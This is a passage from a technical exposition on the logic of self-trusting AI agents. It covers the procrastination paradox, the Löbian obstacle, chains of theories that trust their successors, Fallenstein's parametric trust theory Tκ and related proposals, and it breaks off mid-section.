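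In Herreshoff's chain, the number k also has to code a contradiction in ZF. If it did not, ψ(k) would hold, agent k's theory would trust the next one, and by steps 1 to 4 agent k would have a reason to wait. PA can prove this for all k at once. T–0 proves that some agent presses, so it also proves that ZF is inconsistent. We reached the same false theorem earlier by adding an axiom to every theory in the chain.

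The button example also shows how a false belief can spoil an agent's decisions even if no observation contradicts it. After a million steps without a press, an agent in the chain correctly believes that nobody has pressed the button yet, but it still believes that someone will, so it doesn't press the button itself, though that is all it was built to do.

### How ZFC avoids the paradox

Fallenstein and Soares tell the button story about an agent with two parts. The suggester, which the designers do not fully trust, searches for good actions, and the other part checks its proposals. The agent departs from its fallback action only if the suggester supplies a valid proof, in a theory T, that some other action has at least as high an expected utility (its average payoff, weighted by probability). The designers can see that this is safe because the agent takes either the fallback action or one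 that T proves to be at least as good, and they believe what T proves.

In the button problem, the fallback action is to press, which has utility 1. Waiting has whatever utility the same agent will get at the next step. If T contains its own soundness schema, the agent can apply the designers' argument to its later self, which will either press or do something that T proves to be at least as good as pressing. The agent therefore concludes that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and it waits at every step.

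A theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent, but this inconsistency does not fully explain the agent's behaviour. The theories in Herreshoff's chain are consistent, and its agents still wait.

If T is ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice), the soundness schema is not available. The argument for waiting then fails at the step where the agent has to trust its later self, so the agent takes the fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. They conclude that any way around the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

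The inability to trust a successor is not simply a defect, since it produces the right action in the button problem. But the ZFC agent presses because it cannot justify relying on its later self, not because it has understood that waiting would lead to endless delay. For the same reason, it cannot justify rewrites that are obviously safe. A better design would have to distinguish safe rewrites from deferrals that lead to endless delay.

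### Is infinity to blame?

Some readers find the paradox hard to take seriously. No real sequence of agents is infinite, and many methods of reasoning fail on problems with infinitely many steps, so perhaps it is unreasonable to demand a correct answer here.

A known deadline removes the paradox. Suppose that only presses up to step 100 count and that all the agents know this. Agent 100's theory can refute the claim that a later press will count. Since the theory is consistent, it cannot also prove that claim, so agent 100 presses. Agent 99 trusts agent 100's theory, so it knows that the theory is consistent and that agent 100 will press. Agent 99 therefore waits. All the earlier agents wait too, and they are right that someone will press. The press comes at the last step that counts, which is acceptable because the goal doesn't require an earlier one.

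An agent that does not know the deadline may also behave well. If it cannot rule out that the world ends after the current step, it cannot prove that it will have a successor, so it presses the button immediately.

The remaining case is an agent whose theory includes an endless series of future steps, although the actual world ends. Designers could easily build such an agent, because an infinite future is often simpler to describe than a finite one with an unknown end. The agent waits at every step, so nobody has pressed the button when the world ends. Designers can deal with this case by discounting later outcomes or restricting the agent's goals, but the need for such a measure shows that trust in successors is not safe by itself.

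The theories are still false in a finite world. The theorem is about the statements they prove, and the button is only a convenient way to find one that is false. An agent that used Herreshoff's chain in a world with ten steps would still believe that ZF is inconsistent.

### The missing base case

Another objection is that the agents have made an elementary mistake. An induction needs a starting point, but the first agent's reason for waiting depends on the second's, which depends on the third's, and so on forever. If each agent's successor ranked below it in an ordering that cannot descend forever, some agent would eventually have to press the button.

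This is a good diagnosis, and it also fits Fallenstein and Soares's model, where the utility of waiting equals the utility of whatever the agent does next. If the agent always waits, this definition reduces to the utility of waiting being equal to itself, which is true whether the utility is 0 or 1. The definition doesn't include the requirement that the agent press the button at some actual step.

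But no agent uses induction in its own proof. Each proof has finitely many lines, and each line follows from earlier ones or from what the theory already proves about its successor. The sequence of theories lacks a base case, because each theory relies on the next. Fixing this requires replacing the sequence, and the obvious replacement is the finite ladder T+3, T+2, T+1, T. The agent with T has no successor, so it presses the button. The agent with T+1 can prove this because it knows that T is consistent, and each earlier agent can trust the one after it. Their conclusions are all correct, but a ladder allows only finitely many agents.

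Rewording the goal does not supply a base case either. Suppose the agents want the button to be pressed at some step but not at the step before. A parent can still reason that its child will either bring this about or have a proof that a later agent will, so the parent still waits. A more drastic suggestion is to let the parent shift its child's theorems forward by one time step, replacing t with t + 1. Applied to every theorem, this leads to contradiction. The child can prove that there is a number t with t = 0, and the shifted version states that there is a number t with t + 1 = 0.

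### What a person sees at once

Researchers who take the paradox seriously reply to both objections that people solve the problem easily. Even if time is infinite, they can see that the agent has to press the button rather than leave it to its identical successor, because any reason for the agent to wait is also a reason for the successor to wait. If an agent's formal reasoning cannot reach the same conclusion, the formalism is missing something in human reasoning, and it would be unwise to rely on it for harder decisions before finding out what.

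The reply is persuasive, and the proof of the theorem shows where the missing step is. In step 5, a person looks at all the agents together and concludes that every one of them will wait. T₀ can prove this for any particular agent, such as agent 5 or agent 1,000. But if it could prove that every agent waits, it would contradict its own theorem that someone presses, and it would be inconsistent. The agent therefore cannot consistently accept the person's conclusion without giving up some of its trust in its successor.

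## Trusting only claims that one counterexample would refute

In the button problem, each agent relies on its successor's proof that somebody will eventually press the button. An agent that relied on none of its successor's proofs would avoid this mistake, but it could not approve any successor. At the December 2013 workshop, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a compromise, a chain of theories in which each trusts the next only about Π1 sentences. These sentences claim that every number passes some mechanical check. The chain never ends, and all its theories are true of the standard numbers.

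### A chain of true theories

Call the theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. In Fallenstein's definition, Sₙ consists of PA and one more axiom:

ψ(n) → Con(Sₙ₊₁).

As in Herreshoff's chain, ψ(n) is the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory (here ZFC). If ZFC is consistent, PA proves ψ(n) for each particular n, so Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The short consistency proof for Herreshoff's chain also works for S₀, provided that ZFC is consistent. The later theories are then consistent too, because if Sₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Sₙ could verify the contradiction. Since Sₙ also proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, Sₙ would itself be inconsistent.

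The theories are therefore true, because the only axiom of Sₙ outside PA states that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent if ψ(n) holds, and Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. This step does not work for Herreshoff's chain, because its axioms require the next theory to prove only true statements, and a consistent theory can prove false ones.

An agent that reasons in S₀ does not believe that ZFC is inconsistent, since S₀ proves nothing false. It does not believe that ZFC is consistent either, because ZFC can prove that S₀ and S₁ are consistent, so it proves everything that S₀ does, and it cannot prove its own consistency. S₀ therefore has nonstandard models in which some nonstandard number codes a contradiction in ZFC and the chain stops there. But the standard numbers are also a model of S₀, so an agent can use S₀ without believing anything false about them.

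The chain does not have to depend on set theory. Fallenstein notes that ψ(n) could instead state that n does not code a contradiction in S₀. If S₀ were inconsistent, it would then be equivalent to a theory built from PA by adding finitely many consistency statements, one at a time. Anyone who accepts that PA is true must accept that every such theory is consistent, and therefore that S₀ is too.

### What a consistency proof is worth to an agent

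A consistent extension of PA never proves a false Π1 sentence, since PA could verify the counterexample. If a child reasoning in S₁ proves that a controller program never issues a forbidden command, a parent that knows S₁ is consistent can conclude that the child's claim is true.

Conversely, 0 = 1 is trivially a Π1 sentence, and trusting S₁ about it means believing that S₁ does not prove it, which is to believe that S₁ is consistent. Trusting a theory's consistency is therefore equivalent to trusting its Π1 theorems.

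To approve the child, the parent needs to show that if S₁ proves "b leads to G", then b does lead to G. Suppose a program can check whether the child performs b, and the goal G is a Π1 sentence. Then "If the child performs b, then G" is also Π1, so S₀ lets the parent trust S₁'s proof of it. The child can approve a grandchild that reasons in S₂ in the same way, and the line of successors has no fixed end.

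The button proof fails at its third step, which requires each theory to trust the next about the sentence "some later agent presses the button". Only an endless future without a press would refute that sentence, and consistency does not rule out such a future. The derivation of Herreshoff's false theorem fails for a similar reason, because it relies on trusting a claim that some number codes a contradiction.

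The agents lose some mathematical strength as a result. Each Sₙ amounts to PA with one true Π1 sentence added. Even with every true Π1 sentence added, PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which every descendant in Herreshoff's chain can prove. The usual measure of a theory's strength is its proof-theoretic ordinal. This never rises along the new chain, and ordinals cannot fall forever, so from some generation onwards it stays the same. Fallenstein conjectured that it equals PA's ordinal from the start.

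### How much trust a computable chain allows

Logicians had found such a chain long before the workshop. Haim Gaifman asked whether there could be a computable sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently showed that there could. In Łełyk and Walsh's statement of the result, the theories can all be true extensions of PA. The second half of the theorem is that PA cannot prove, in a single statement, that every theory in the sequence proves the next consistent. This restriction also applies to Herreshoff's chain. The chain of S theories satisfies it because PA cannot prove ψ(n) for all n at once.

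Pakhomov and Walsh's impossibility theorem for Σ2 sentences applies to every computable sequence of theories, including those for which PA cannot prove that each theory trusts the next.

| Property of each theory, which it also proves of the next | Must the base theory prove that every theory does this? | Does a computable sequence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | No | Yes (Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay; Fallenstein) |
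| Consistent | Yes | No (Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay) |
| Proves no false Σ1 sentence | No | Yes (Pakhomov and Walsh) |
| Proves no false Σ2 sentence | No | No (Pakhomov and Walsh) |

Pakhomov and Walsh prove both negative results by dropping the first theory, T₀, from the sequence and showing that T₀ is consistent with the claim that the rest still has the required form. In one result, the base theory proves this claim, so T₀ proves it too and only has to be consistent. In the other, the base theory does not prove it, so T₀ must prove no false Σ2 sentence and must also prove that T₁ proves none, so that T₁ can start the shorter sequence.

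S₀ is a true theory, so it proves no false Σ2 sentence. But it proves only that S₁ is consistent, so the argument cannot start again from S₁. The negative results therefore do not rule out the S chain.

A chain of true theories allows more than trust in Π1 sentences. The theories in Pakhomov and Walsh's Σ1 sequence have a false axiom, but a later construction by Łełyk and Walsh avoids this. Each theory adds to PA only the claim that the next theory proves no false Σ1 sentence. Before listing this claim as an axiom, the program that lists the theory's axioms takes the Σ1 sentences that a certain stronger theory proves with code numbers up to n and, for each one, searches for a number that makes it true. The stronger theory proves no false Σ1 sentence, so the search always ends and the program then lists the extra axiom, which is true.

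An agent using these theories could trust its successor's proof that a program halts, and even its proof that somebody will press the button. But establishing that trust might take a very long time, because the length of the search eventually exceeds any limit that PA can prove to exist. This fits the earlier result that agents with such limits run out of time and press. The S chain requires only a check of ψ(n), so it looks much more usable, although it covers fewer claims.

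For Σ2 sentences, no amount of waiting is enough. Łełyk and Walsh construct sequences at this level and above, but no program can list any of them. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), a survey of this work, describes the Σ2 soundness result as showing that there are no "simple" descending sequences. An agent's program determines its successor's program, so a designer cannot use the sequences that Łełyk and Walsh construct.

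### Discounted utility as a Π1 claim

A goal such as "never destroy the world" is either met or not, but many agent designs compare plans by total utility over an infinite future. Fallenstein and Soares showed how to express such a comparison as a Π1 sentence when later steps count for less.

In their model, each step has a weight and an expected utility between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of one half, the weights can be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. The agent may replace its fallback plan with another only if it can prove that the new plan's weighted total utility is at least as high. Calculating either total directly would take infinitely many steps.

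But after any finite number of steps, the weight still to come limits how much the totals can change. The new plan can earn at most what it has earned so far plus all the remaining weight, and the fallback earns at least what it has earned so far. If the new plan's upper limit ever drops below the fallback's lower limit, the new plan is worse. The required sentence is therefore:

For every m and k, the new plan's weighted utility over its first m steps, plus the weight remaining after step m, is at least the fallback's weighted utility over its first k steps.

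Suppose the fallback has utility 0.4 at every step, for a total of 0.4. Plan A has utility 0 at the first step and 1 afterwards, for a total of 0.5. Plan B has utility 0 at the first two steps and 1 afterwards, for a total of 0.25.

| Steps checked | Weight remaining | Most that A can earn | Most that B can earn | Least that the fallback can earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
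| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Plan B fails after two steps because it can earn at most 0.25, while the fallback already guarantees 0.3. Plan A never fails because its limit stays at 0.5 and the fallback never exceeds 0.4.

The Π1 sentence is equivalent to the original comparison. If the new plan's total is at least as high as the fallback's, no finite check can fail, because the upper limit is never below the new plan's total and the lower limit is never above the fallback's. If the new plan's total is lower, some finite check fails, because the limits converge to the two totals.

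A program must be able to carry out the check. Fallenstein and Soares therefore require the utilities, the weights and the total of all the weights to be rational numbers that a program can calculate. The program finds the remaining weight by subtracting the weights already used from the total. Under these conditions, an agent with Sₙ can trust a proof in Sₙ₊₁ that one plan is at least as good as another.

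Discounting also changes the button problem. Suppose the agent receives utility 1 at every step from the press onwards. A press at the first step is worth 1, a press at the second is worth 1/2, and never pressing is worth 0. Waiting is provably worse than pressing at once, so the agent presses. But its utility now depends on when it presses, which the original agent's did not.

### Which goals fit

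"No disaster happens by time t, for every t" is a Π1 goal if a program can check what has happened by any given time. Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example, assuming that the world is computable and that only a limited amount of computation happens before each time t. "The button is pressed by step 100" is also Π1, because a finite check settles it. So is "every request gets an answer within ten steps", because one late answer refutes it.

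The restriction excludes "the button is pressed eventually" and "every request eventually gets an answer", because however long the wait has been, the press or the answer may still come. People who verify software make much the same distinction between safety properties, which rule out bad events, and liveness properties, which require good events to happen eventually.

An agent can still pursue a goal that cannot be stated as a claim that one counterexample would refute. It can press the button itself, or approve a successor after proving directly what that successor will do. But it cannot approve a successor on the ground that the successor will have its own proof that the goal is met. This limits the delegation that the chain of successors was meant to allow.

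The restriction suits part of the job Fallenstein and Soares had in mind. They adopted Ben Goertzel's description of a safe AI as "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". In their design, the proof checker guards against destruction, and the suggester has to find beneficial actions.

### Should every goal have this form?

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of agents, has argued that the procrastination paradox is not a severe problem for tiling and only shows that a utility function should be upper semicontinuous. This means that if an infinite history has utility below some level, it has a finite initial part such that every history beginning with that part is also below that level. For a goal that is either met or not, every failure must become certain after finitely many steps.

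The button goal lacks this property. A history in which nobody ever presses the button has utility 0, but after any finite part of it, a press could still raise the utility to 1. Π1 goals have the property, and they also let a program recognise when failure has become certain.

One reason to want semicontinuity has nothing to do with proofs. Suppose that pressing the button at step n is worth 1 − 1/n and never pressing is worth 0. Each step of delay improves the result, so there is no best time to press, and an agent that always waits for something better gets nothing. If the utility function is upper semicontinuous and there are finitely many possibilities at each step, a best history always exists.

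If the world might end, the utility function must also cover finite histories. Kosoy considered giving each finite history the worst utility of any of its continuations, which preserves semicontinuity. But a world that ended would then score as badly as one that turned into hell, which Kosoy found unattractive.

Discounting is a stronger condition than upper semicontinuity because it makes utility continuous, so events after a late enough time can make almost no difference in either direction. One participant in the discussion asked whether there is any time t at which it would be almost as good for a wonderful human civilization to die out as to continue indefinitely. With a discount factor of one half, a perfect world that ends after ten steps scores more than 0.999 out of 1. A factor closer to 1 only makes this problem arise later.

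This objection does not apply to every Π1 goal. "Civilization never dies out" is Π1 if a program can check at each step whether civilization still exists, and an agent could adopt it without discounting. But that goal is crude, since it treats extinction tomorrow and extinction in a billion years as equally bad.

Another objection is that a theory of rational preference should not forbid someone from caring whether a button is ever pressed. Requiring utility functions to be computable rules out this preference, because computable utility functions must be continuous and this one is not. Kosoy replied that discontinuous utility functions have other problems besides being uncomputable. The example with no best time to press supports this reply, but the original button goal does not have that problem, since pressing immediately is as good as any other choice.

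The objection is strongest for goals such as "every disease eventually has a cure". Designers can add a deadline or a discount rate, which would be sensible for many practical purposes. But an agent with a deadline of 2100 would place no value on a cure found in 2101, even though the people who wanted the cure still would.

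## Parametric trust: safety for an unspecified number of steps

An agent with a fixed deadline ignores whatever happens afterward. In August 2012, Fallenstein proposed a design in which the agent works to a deadline without knowing when it is. Before acting, the agent must prove that the action is safe for κ steps, where κ is a number it knows nothing about. The proof cannot depend on the value of κ, so the action is safe for any number of steps.

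Fallenstein called this parametric polymorphism, after the programming language feature that lets a programmer write a function once and apply it to data of any type. Similarly, a theory that mentions κ can stand for a series of theories, one for each value of κ. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, the post that introduced the idea, compares it with the usual remedy for paradoxes of self-reference, which replaces one theory with a hierarchy such as PA, PA+1, PA+2. Fallenstein wanted an object that occupies many levels of the hierarchy at the same time. The post's proof contained a mistake, and Fallenstein published a corrected version four days later in *How to cheat Löb's theorem*.

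### The theory Tκ and why it is true

The corrected theory, Tκ, starts from PA with the constant κ added to its language. For every formula φ, it also has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ−1]).

Here □φ means that Tκ proves φ, and φ[κ−1] is φ with every κ replaced by κ − 1. If φ contains a variable, the axiom covers all its values at once. For example, if κ is greater than 0 and Tκ proves that a program is safe for κ steps, then the program is safe for κ − 1 steps.

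Tκ therefore refers to itself, unlike the theories in Herreshoff's chain, which refer only to later ones. But its axioms guarantee its theorems only when κ is above 0, and then only with a smaller number in place of κ. Induction on the value of κ shows that, with these two restrictions, every axiom is true of the standard numbers, whichever standard number κ stands for.

1. Let κ be 0. The condition κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms hold trivially. The axioms of PA hold whatever κ is.
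2. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then every theorem of Tκ is also true when κ is n.
3. Now let κ be n + 1, and suppose that Tκ proves φ. By step 2, φ is true when κ is n.
4. So φ[κ−1] is true when κ is n + 1, because κ − 1 is then n. This is what the axiom for φ requires.

Step 3 relies on the fact that the formula □φ contains no κ, even if φ does, because □φ refers to φ only by its code number. This confused several of the post's first readers. Whether Tκ proves φ is a fact about strings of symbols, so it stays the same when we change the value of κ.

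Putting 15 in place of κ produces a new theory that is stronger than Tκ and does not trust itself. One reader suspected that it would trust itself without restriction, which Löb's theorem rules out. But its axioms, such as "if Tκ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", express trust in Tκ, which does not have κ = 15 as an axiom.

Each value of κ gives one rung of the finite ladder PA, PA+1, PA+2, and so on. If κ is 0, Tκ reduces to PA. If κ is 1, the axioms state that any statement Tκ proves is true when κ is set to 0 in it. Replacing κ with 0 throughout a Tκ proof gives a PA proof, so these axioms amount to the soundness schema for PA, and the theory is PA+1. By the same reasoning, setting κ to 2 gives PA+2.

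### An agent that approves itself

Fallenstein tested the theory on a game run by Professor Quirrell, a character from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The player starts with one point. In each round, Quirrell shows the player a program, and the player can stop and keep the score, double it and continue, or self-destruct and lose everything. If the player doubles, that program becomes the player in the next round, and Quirrell shows it another program. Quirrell will make the player self-destruct if he can, so the player should double only if the program it is shown never self-destructs and doubles only when shown programs with the same property.

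An agent that searches for safety proofs in PA+7 will accept an agent that uses PA+6 but not a copy of itself, so the chain of successors is again finite. The agent based on Tκ checks a fixed but astronomically large number of the theory's theorems. It doubles if one of them states that the offered program is safe for κ steps, and otherwise it keeps its winnings. A program is safe for n steps if neither it nor any line of programs it accepts can self-destruct within n moves. When Quirrell offers the agent its own source code, the agent can reason in Tκ as follows.

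1. If the agent accepts a program p, then Tκ proves that p is safe for κ steps. This follows from reading the agent's code.
2. If κ is above 0, the axiom for this claim implies that p is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. The agent itself never self-destructs, and every program it accepts is safe for κ − 1 steps. So the agent is safe for κ steps.
4. If κ is 0, there are no steps to check, and the agent is again safe for κ steps.

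This proof is short, so the agent finds it and accepts itself. The proof doesn't require simulating the successor or depend on how many theorems the successor checks, so the agent can also accept a successor that searches much further than it does.

The players do not have to rely on the agent's own claim that it is safe, because we know from the induction that every theorem of Tκ is true for every standard value of κ. If Tκ proves that p is safe for κ steps, then p is safe for 10 steps, for 1,000 steps and for any other standard number of steps.

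### A parent, a child and three remaining steps

In a design for agents that act in the world, time steps replace the rounds. An agent at step t takes an action only if Tκ proves that the action keeps the world safe through step t + κ. Suppose a parent at step t considers building a child that will act at step t + 1 under the same rule.

If κ is 0, the parent has to show only that building the child does no harm at step t. If κ is above 0, the parent knows that the child will act only on a proof that the world stays safe through step (t + 1) + κ. The trust axiom lets the parent conclude that the world stays safe, but with κ replaced by κ − 1. Because the child acts one step later, this still guarantees safety through step (t + 1) + (κ − 1) = t + κ, which is what the parent needed to prove.

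Suppose we read the parent's κ as 3 from outside the system. Whether the parent's conclusion is true then depends on the child's theorem with κ read as 2, which depends on the grandchild's with κ read as 1, and so on.

| Agent | Acts at step | Proves the world safe through | Its κ, in the parent's argument | Last step covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | t | t + κ | 3 | t + 3 |
| Child | t + 1 | (t + 1) + κ | 2 | t + 3 |
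| Grandchild | t + 2 | (t + 2) + κ | 1 | t + 3 |
| Great-grandchild | t + 3 | (t + 3) + κ | 0 | t + 3 |

When κ is read as 0, the great-grandchild's theorem covers only the step at which it acts, and it cannot rely on the soundness of any later proof. This provides the base case that the button agents lacked. The purely arithmetical theorems of Tκ are true, so if an agent using Tκ proves that a later agent will press the button, a later agent will press it. Agents that use Tκ therefore do not all wait forever in the button problem.

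All four agents use the same theory and the same rule, and nothing inside them counts down from 3, so the great-grandchild can approve a child of its own just as the parent did. If we read the great-grandchild's κ as 3, its theorem covers the steps through t + 6. If we read the parent's κ as 1,000 instead, the parent's theorem covers the steps through t + 1,000.

### What happens if the agent learns something about κ

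If we add κ > 0 to the theory, agents no longer have to treat κ = 0 as a separate case. The addition seems harmless, since we can read κ as any number we like. Let T′ be the resulting theory, with trust axioms that refer to proofs in T′.

1. With 0 = 1 in place of φ, the trust axiom states that if κ is above 0 and T′ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Replacing κ with κ − 1 changes nothing, because 0 = 1 does not contain κ.
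2. T′ also proves that κ is above 0. It therefore proves that if T′ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1.
3. T′ has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

The same problem appears in the soundness proof, whose first step sets κ to 0. T′ has an axiom that is false for that value, so the induction cannot start.

If we added an upper limit such as κ < 100 to the theory, it would remain consistent, since the induction works up to 99. But an agent could then prove that a bomb with a timer set for 150 steps is safe for κ steps. The agent's theory must not prove that κ is large, because it would then be inconsistent, or that κ is small, because the agent could then take unsafe actions.

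We can, however, add information about κ from outside, as a separate axiom that proofs in Tκ cannot use. The trust axioms stay the same, so □ still refers to proofs in Tκ. As Fallenstein explained to a commenter, Tκ with the outside axiom κ = 12 is a true theory that proves Tκ consistent. This is no more paradoxical than PA+1 proving PA consistent.

We can even add the axioms κ > 0, κ > 1, κ > 2 and so on. *An angle of attack* suggests doing this for the earlier version of the theory, and it works for Tκ too. As with PA and the constant c, any proof uses only finitely many of the added axioms, and a large enough standard value of κ satisfies all of those. The extended theory is therefore consistent and arithmetically sound.

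In every model of the extended theory, κ is a nonstandard number, larger than every standard number. Trust does not run out because κ − 1, κ − 2 and every other number we can reach by subtracting 1 finitely many times are also larger than every standard number. Unlike the agents in Herreshoff's chain, an agent with a nonstandard κ does not conclude that set theory is inconsistent. We can return to the standard numbers at any time by dropping the extra axioms.

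The extra axioms do not help the agent's descendants, though, because only Tκ itself passes unchanged from parent to child. Suppose a parent uses Tκ with κ > 100 and its child uses Tκ with κ > 99. To rely on the child's proof, the parent must prove the child's extra axiom with κ replaced by κ − 1, which it can do because κ > 100 implies κ − 1 > 99. But the grandchild can then use only κ > 98, and the limit keeps falling with each generation, as it did on the finite ladder. If the child may use the axiom κ > n for any n, the parent would have to prove that κ − 1 is above every number the child might choose, and its axioms do not imply this.

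### What would it mean to believe Tκ?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included the method in their 2013 paper but did not recommend it as the belief system of a real agent. They found it unclear what κ would represent to the agent, and people working on the method nicknamed it "the number of ineffable mystery". They also doubted that believing Tκ corresponded to any rational state of mind.

The designers read "safe for κ steps" as an abbreviation for "safe for 0 steps, safe for 1 step, safe for 2 steps" and so on. They can do so because they can show by induction that every theorem of Tκ is true for every value of κ. The agent cannot accept that induction without concluding that its own theory is consistent. When it proves that an action is safe for κ steps, it therefore does not conclude that the action is safe for 1,000 steps. It has to treat κ as one particular unknown number. Doubt about this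 guarantee seems justified, since no observation or calculation could ever tell the agent anything about that number.

The agent also does not care what happens after κ steps. If κ is 0, it cannot rule out that Tκ is inconsistent and that its child will therefore do something terrible. It builds the child anyway, because that would happen after the only step the agent cares about.

This indifference is less dangerous than it sounds. To accept the bomb with a timer set for 150 steps, the agent would need to prove that κ is less than 150, and Tκ does not prove this. As long as κ is only a symbol in the agent's proofs, no disaster at a definite date can fall safely beyond it. (A designer who stored an actual value of κ in the program would create such a date.)

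The indifference does more harm when the agent compares benefits. Suppose that an investment loses 1 unit of utility now and gains 5 units at the next step, and the agent counts utility through step t + κ. If κ is 0, only the loss counts. Tκ is true for κ = 0, so Tκ cannot prove that the investment is worthwhile, and the agent declines it. The agent would decline any other plan that starts with a loss, however large the later gain. Counting utility through step t + 1,000 + κ would not be a simple fix, because if κ is 0, the agent would have to establish its child's behaviour for 1,000 steps without trusting any of the child's proofs.

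The method therefore suits goals that divide into a separate requirement for each step, such as "no disaster happens at step t". The chain of true theories that trust one another about Π1 sentences has the same restriction. The goal "the button is pressed eventually" does not divide in this way, and "the button is pressed within κ steps" would force the agent to press immediately, in case κ is 0.

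### The theorem prover on the next desk

In *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013), Fallenstein described a different test of self-trust. An AI that reasons in PA finds a separate theorem prover in its environment and verifies that this machine also uses PA. The prover displays a lemma useful to the AI. A person in this position would use the lemma, but the AI cannot, because doing so would require the soundness schema for PA.

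Replacing PA with Tκ in both machines does not solve the problem. If the prover displays a lemma φ, the AI can conclude only that if κ > 0, then φ[κ−1] holds. If φ does not mention κ, then φ[κ−1] is the same as φ, but the AI still has to assume that κ > 0. If the prover took the lemma from another such machine, the AI has to assume that κ > 1, and each further machine in the series raises this bound by 1.

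A parent also loses one unit of κ when it relies on its child's proof, but it regains that unit because the child acts one step later. When another prover offers a lemma during the current step, nothing makes up for the loss. The axiom therefore works for successors because each acts one step after its parent, but it gives no general reason to believe other reasoners that use the same theory.

### How much mathematics the agents have

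Fallenstein had also noticed a limitation in 2012: Tκ proves exactly what PA proves about ordinary arithmetic. If Tκ proves a sentence that does not mention κ, replacing κ with 0 throughout the proof gives a proof in PA. The version of the theory in *An angle of attack* goes one level higher, to PA+1, but Fallenstein still called it "rather weak".

For example, Tκ proves that Goodstein's theorem holds if κ > 0, by the same reasoning as PA+1, but it does not prove the theorem unconditionally. An agent that needs the theorem to show that an action is safe for κ steps must therefore handle the case κ = 0 separately, by showing that the action does no immediate harm. This may be easy, so the agent can sometimes use mathematics that it does not fully believe.

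The agents keep the same strength in every generation, since they all use Tκ, but a parent always regards its child as weaker than itself. If the parent assumes that κ is 5, it can reason with the strength of PA+5, but it trusts the child's theorems only with κ read as 4, which corresponds to PA+4. The loss of strength that occurred in the agents' programs on the finite ladder now occurs in their beliefs about one another.

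The computer engineer Wei Dai asked for an example of a problem that parametric polymorphism solves and quining does not. A quining agent can refer to its own source code and accept any successor that it proves equivalent to itself. Fallenstein said this was a good point but had no answer at the time.

Yudkowsky objected that quining treats self-modification as a special case. If the agent built a copy of itself out of transistors as an ordinary action, the copy would not get the same special treatment. He also objected that quining breaks the Vingean principle, because the parent has to know in advance exactly what its child will do. Another commenter answered the second objection with a version of Quirrell's game in which the first program has too little time to compute its successors' choices, but a quining program still accepts them. The first objection is the better argument for Tκ,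 because a parent using Tκ approves a child by the same rule as any other action. Quirrell's game does not test this, since its only actions are accepting a program, stopping and self-destructing.

### Kosoy's oracle

Vanessa Kosoy modified the method so that the agent's goal does not need a deadline. The agent can ask an oracle, a black box attached to its program, whether κ is above n for any number n, and the oracle always answers yes. The agent performs an action if the oracle has confirmed that κ is above some n and the agent has a proof in Tκ that the action achieves the goal if κ is above that n.

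A simple copy of the agent would not work as a child, because the parent interprets the child's κ as κ − 1. Kosoy therefore made the child believe that when it asks the oracle about n, the answer is about whether κ + 1 is above n. The parent interprets the child's κ + 1 as its own κ, so the two agree about what the oracle's answers mean. Trust no longer falls from one generation to the next, and the goal can be something like "at every step m, output m²", without κ as a time limit.

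The agents still believe that κ is an ordinary finite number, so they expect the oracle to eventually answer no, after which a descendant will be unable to build an equally capable successor. Kosoy called this a delusion, since the oracle never answers no.

The delusion brings back the procrastination paradox. Suppose that an agent presses the button whenever it cannot justify another action. For any finite κ, some agent in the line would receive the answer no, fail to justify waiting, and press. The agents can prove this, so they wait. Every theorem they use is true for each finite κ, but the real oracle corresponds to no finite κ. It gives the answers that would be right for a nonstandard κ, and nobody presses the button at any standard step. Kosoy accepted this result and proposed restricting the agents' goals instead, by requiring semicontinuous utility functions.

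She also tried to correct the delusion by letting κ stand for an infinite ordinal, so that an agent could prove its line of successors never ends. She later withdrew this version because of an error. The trust axiom needs a value just below κ, but some ordinals, such as ω, the first infinite one, have no immediate predecessor, and the proof could not rule them out.

### Changing the logic or the arithmetic

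Other attempts to let a theory endorse itself change something more basic than the trust axiom. In 2013, Nik Weaver added to PA a predicate for "assertible", meaning roughly that someone would be justified in asserting the sentence. His axioms for this predicate use intuitionistic logic, so they do not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not assertible. He showed that any arithmetically sound system of this kind can, in effect, verify its own soundness, and he applied this result to agents that may act only under precisely defined conditions. The drawback is that these agents work with "assertible" where an ordinary agent would use "true". Kosoy thought that Weaver's agents would share the delusion of her own agents and expect their line of successors to end.

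Beginning in the 1990s, the logician Dan Willard constructed consistent theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem does not cover them because they are too weak, and they typically cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. A parent could use such a theory, build a child that uses the same one, and know that the child's theory is consistent. But at least one of the three facts about provability used to prove Löb's theorem must fail for such a theory, and a parent needs those facts to reason about what its child can prove.

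### Counting generations without κ

Two later proposals keep the idea of safety for a number of steps but use an ordinary theory. The first, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), by the LessWrong author cousin_it, replaces Quirrell's game with a simpler one. Someone either offers a program X a piece of chocolate or shows it another program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor that those accept, and so on. X can consult an oracle that reports whether PA proves a given sentence.

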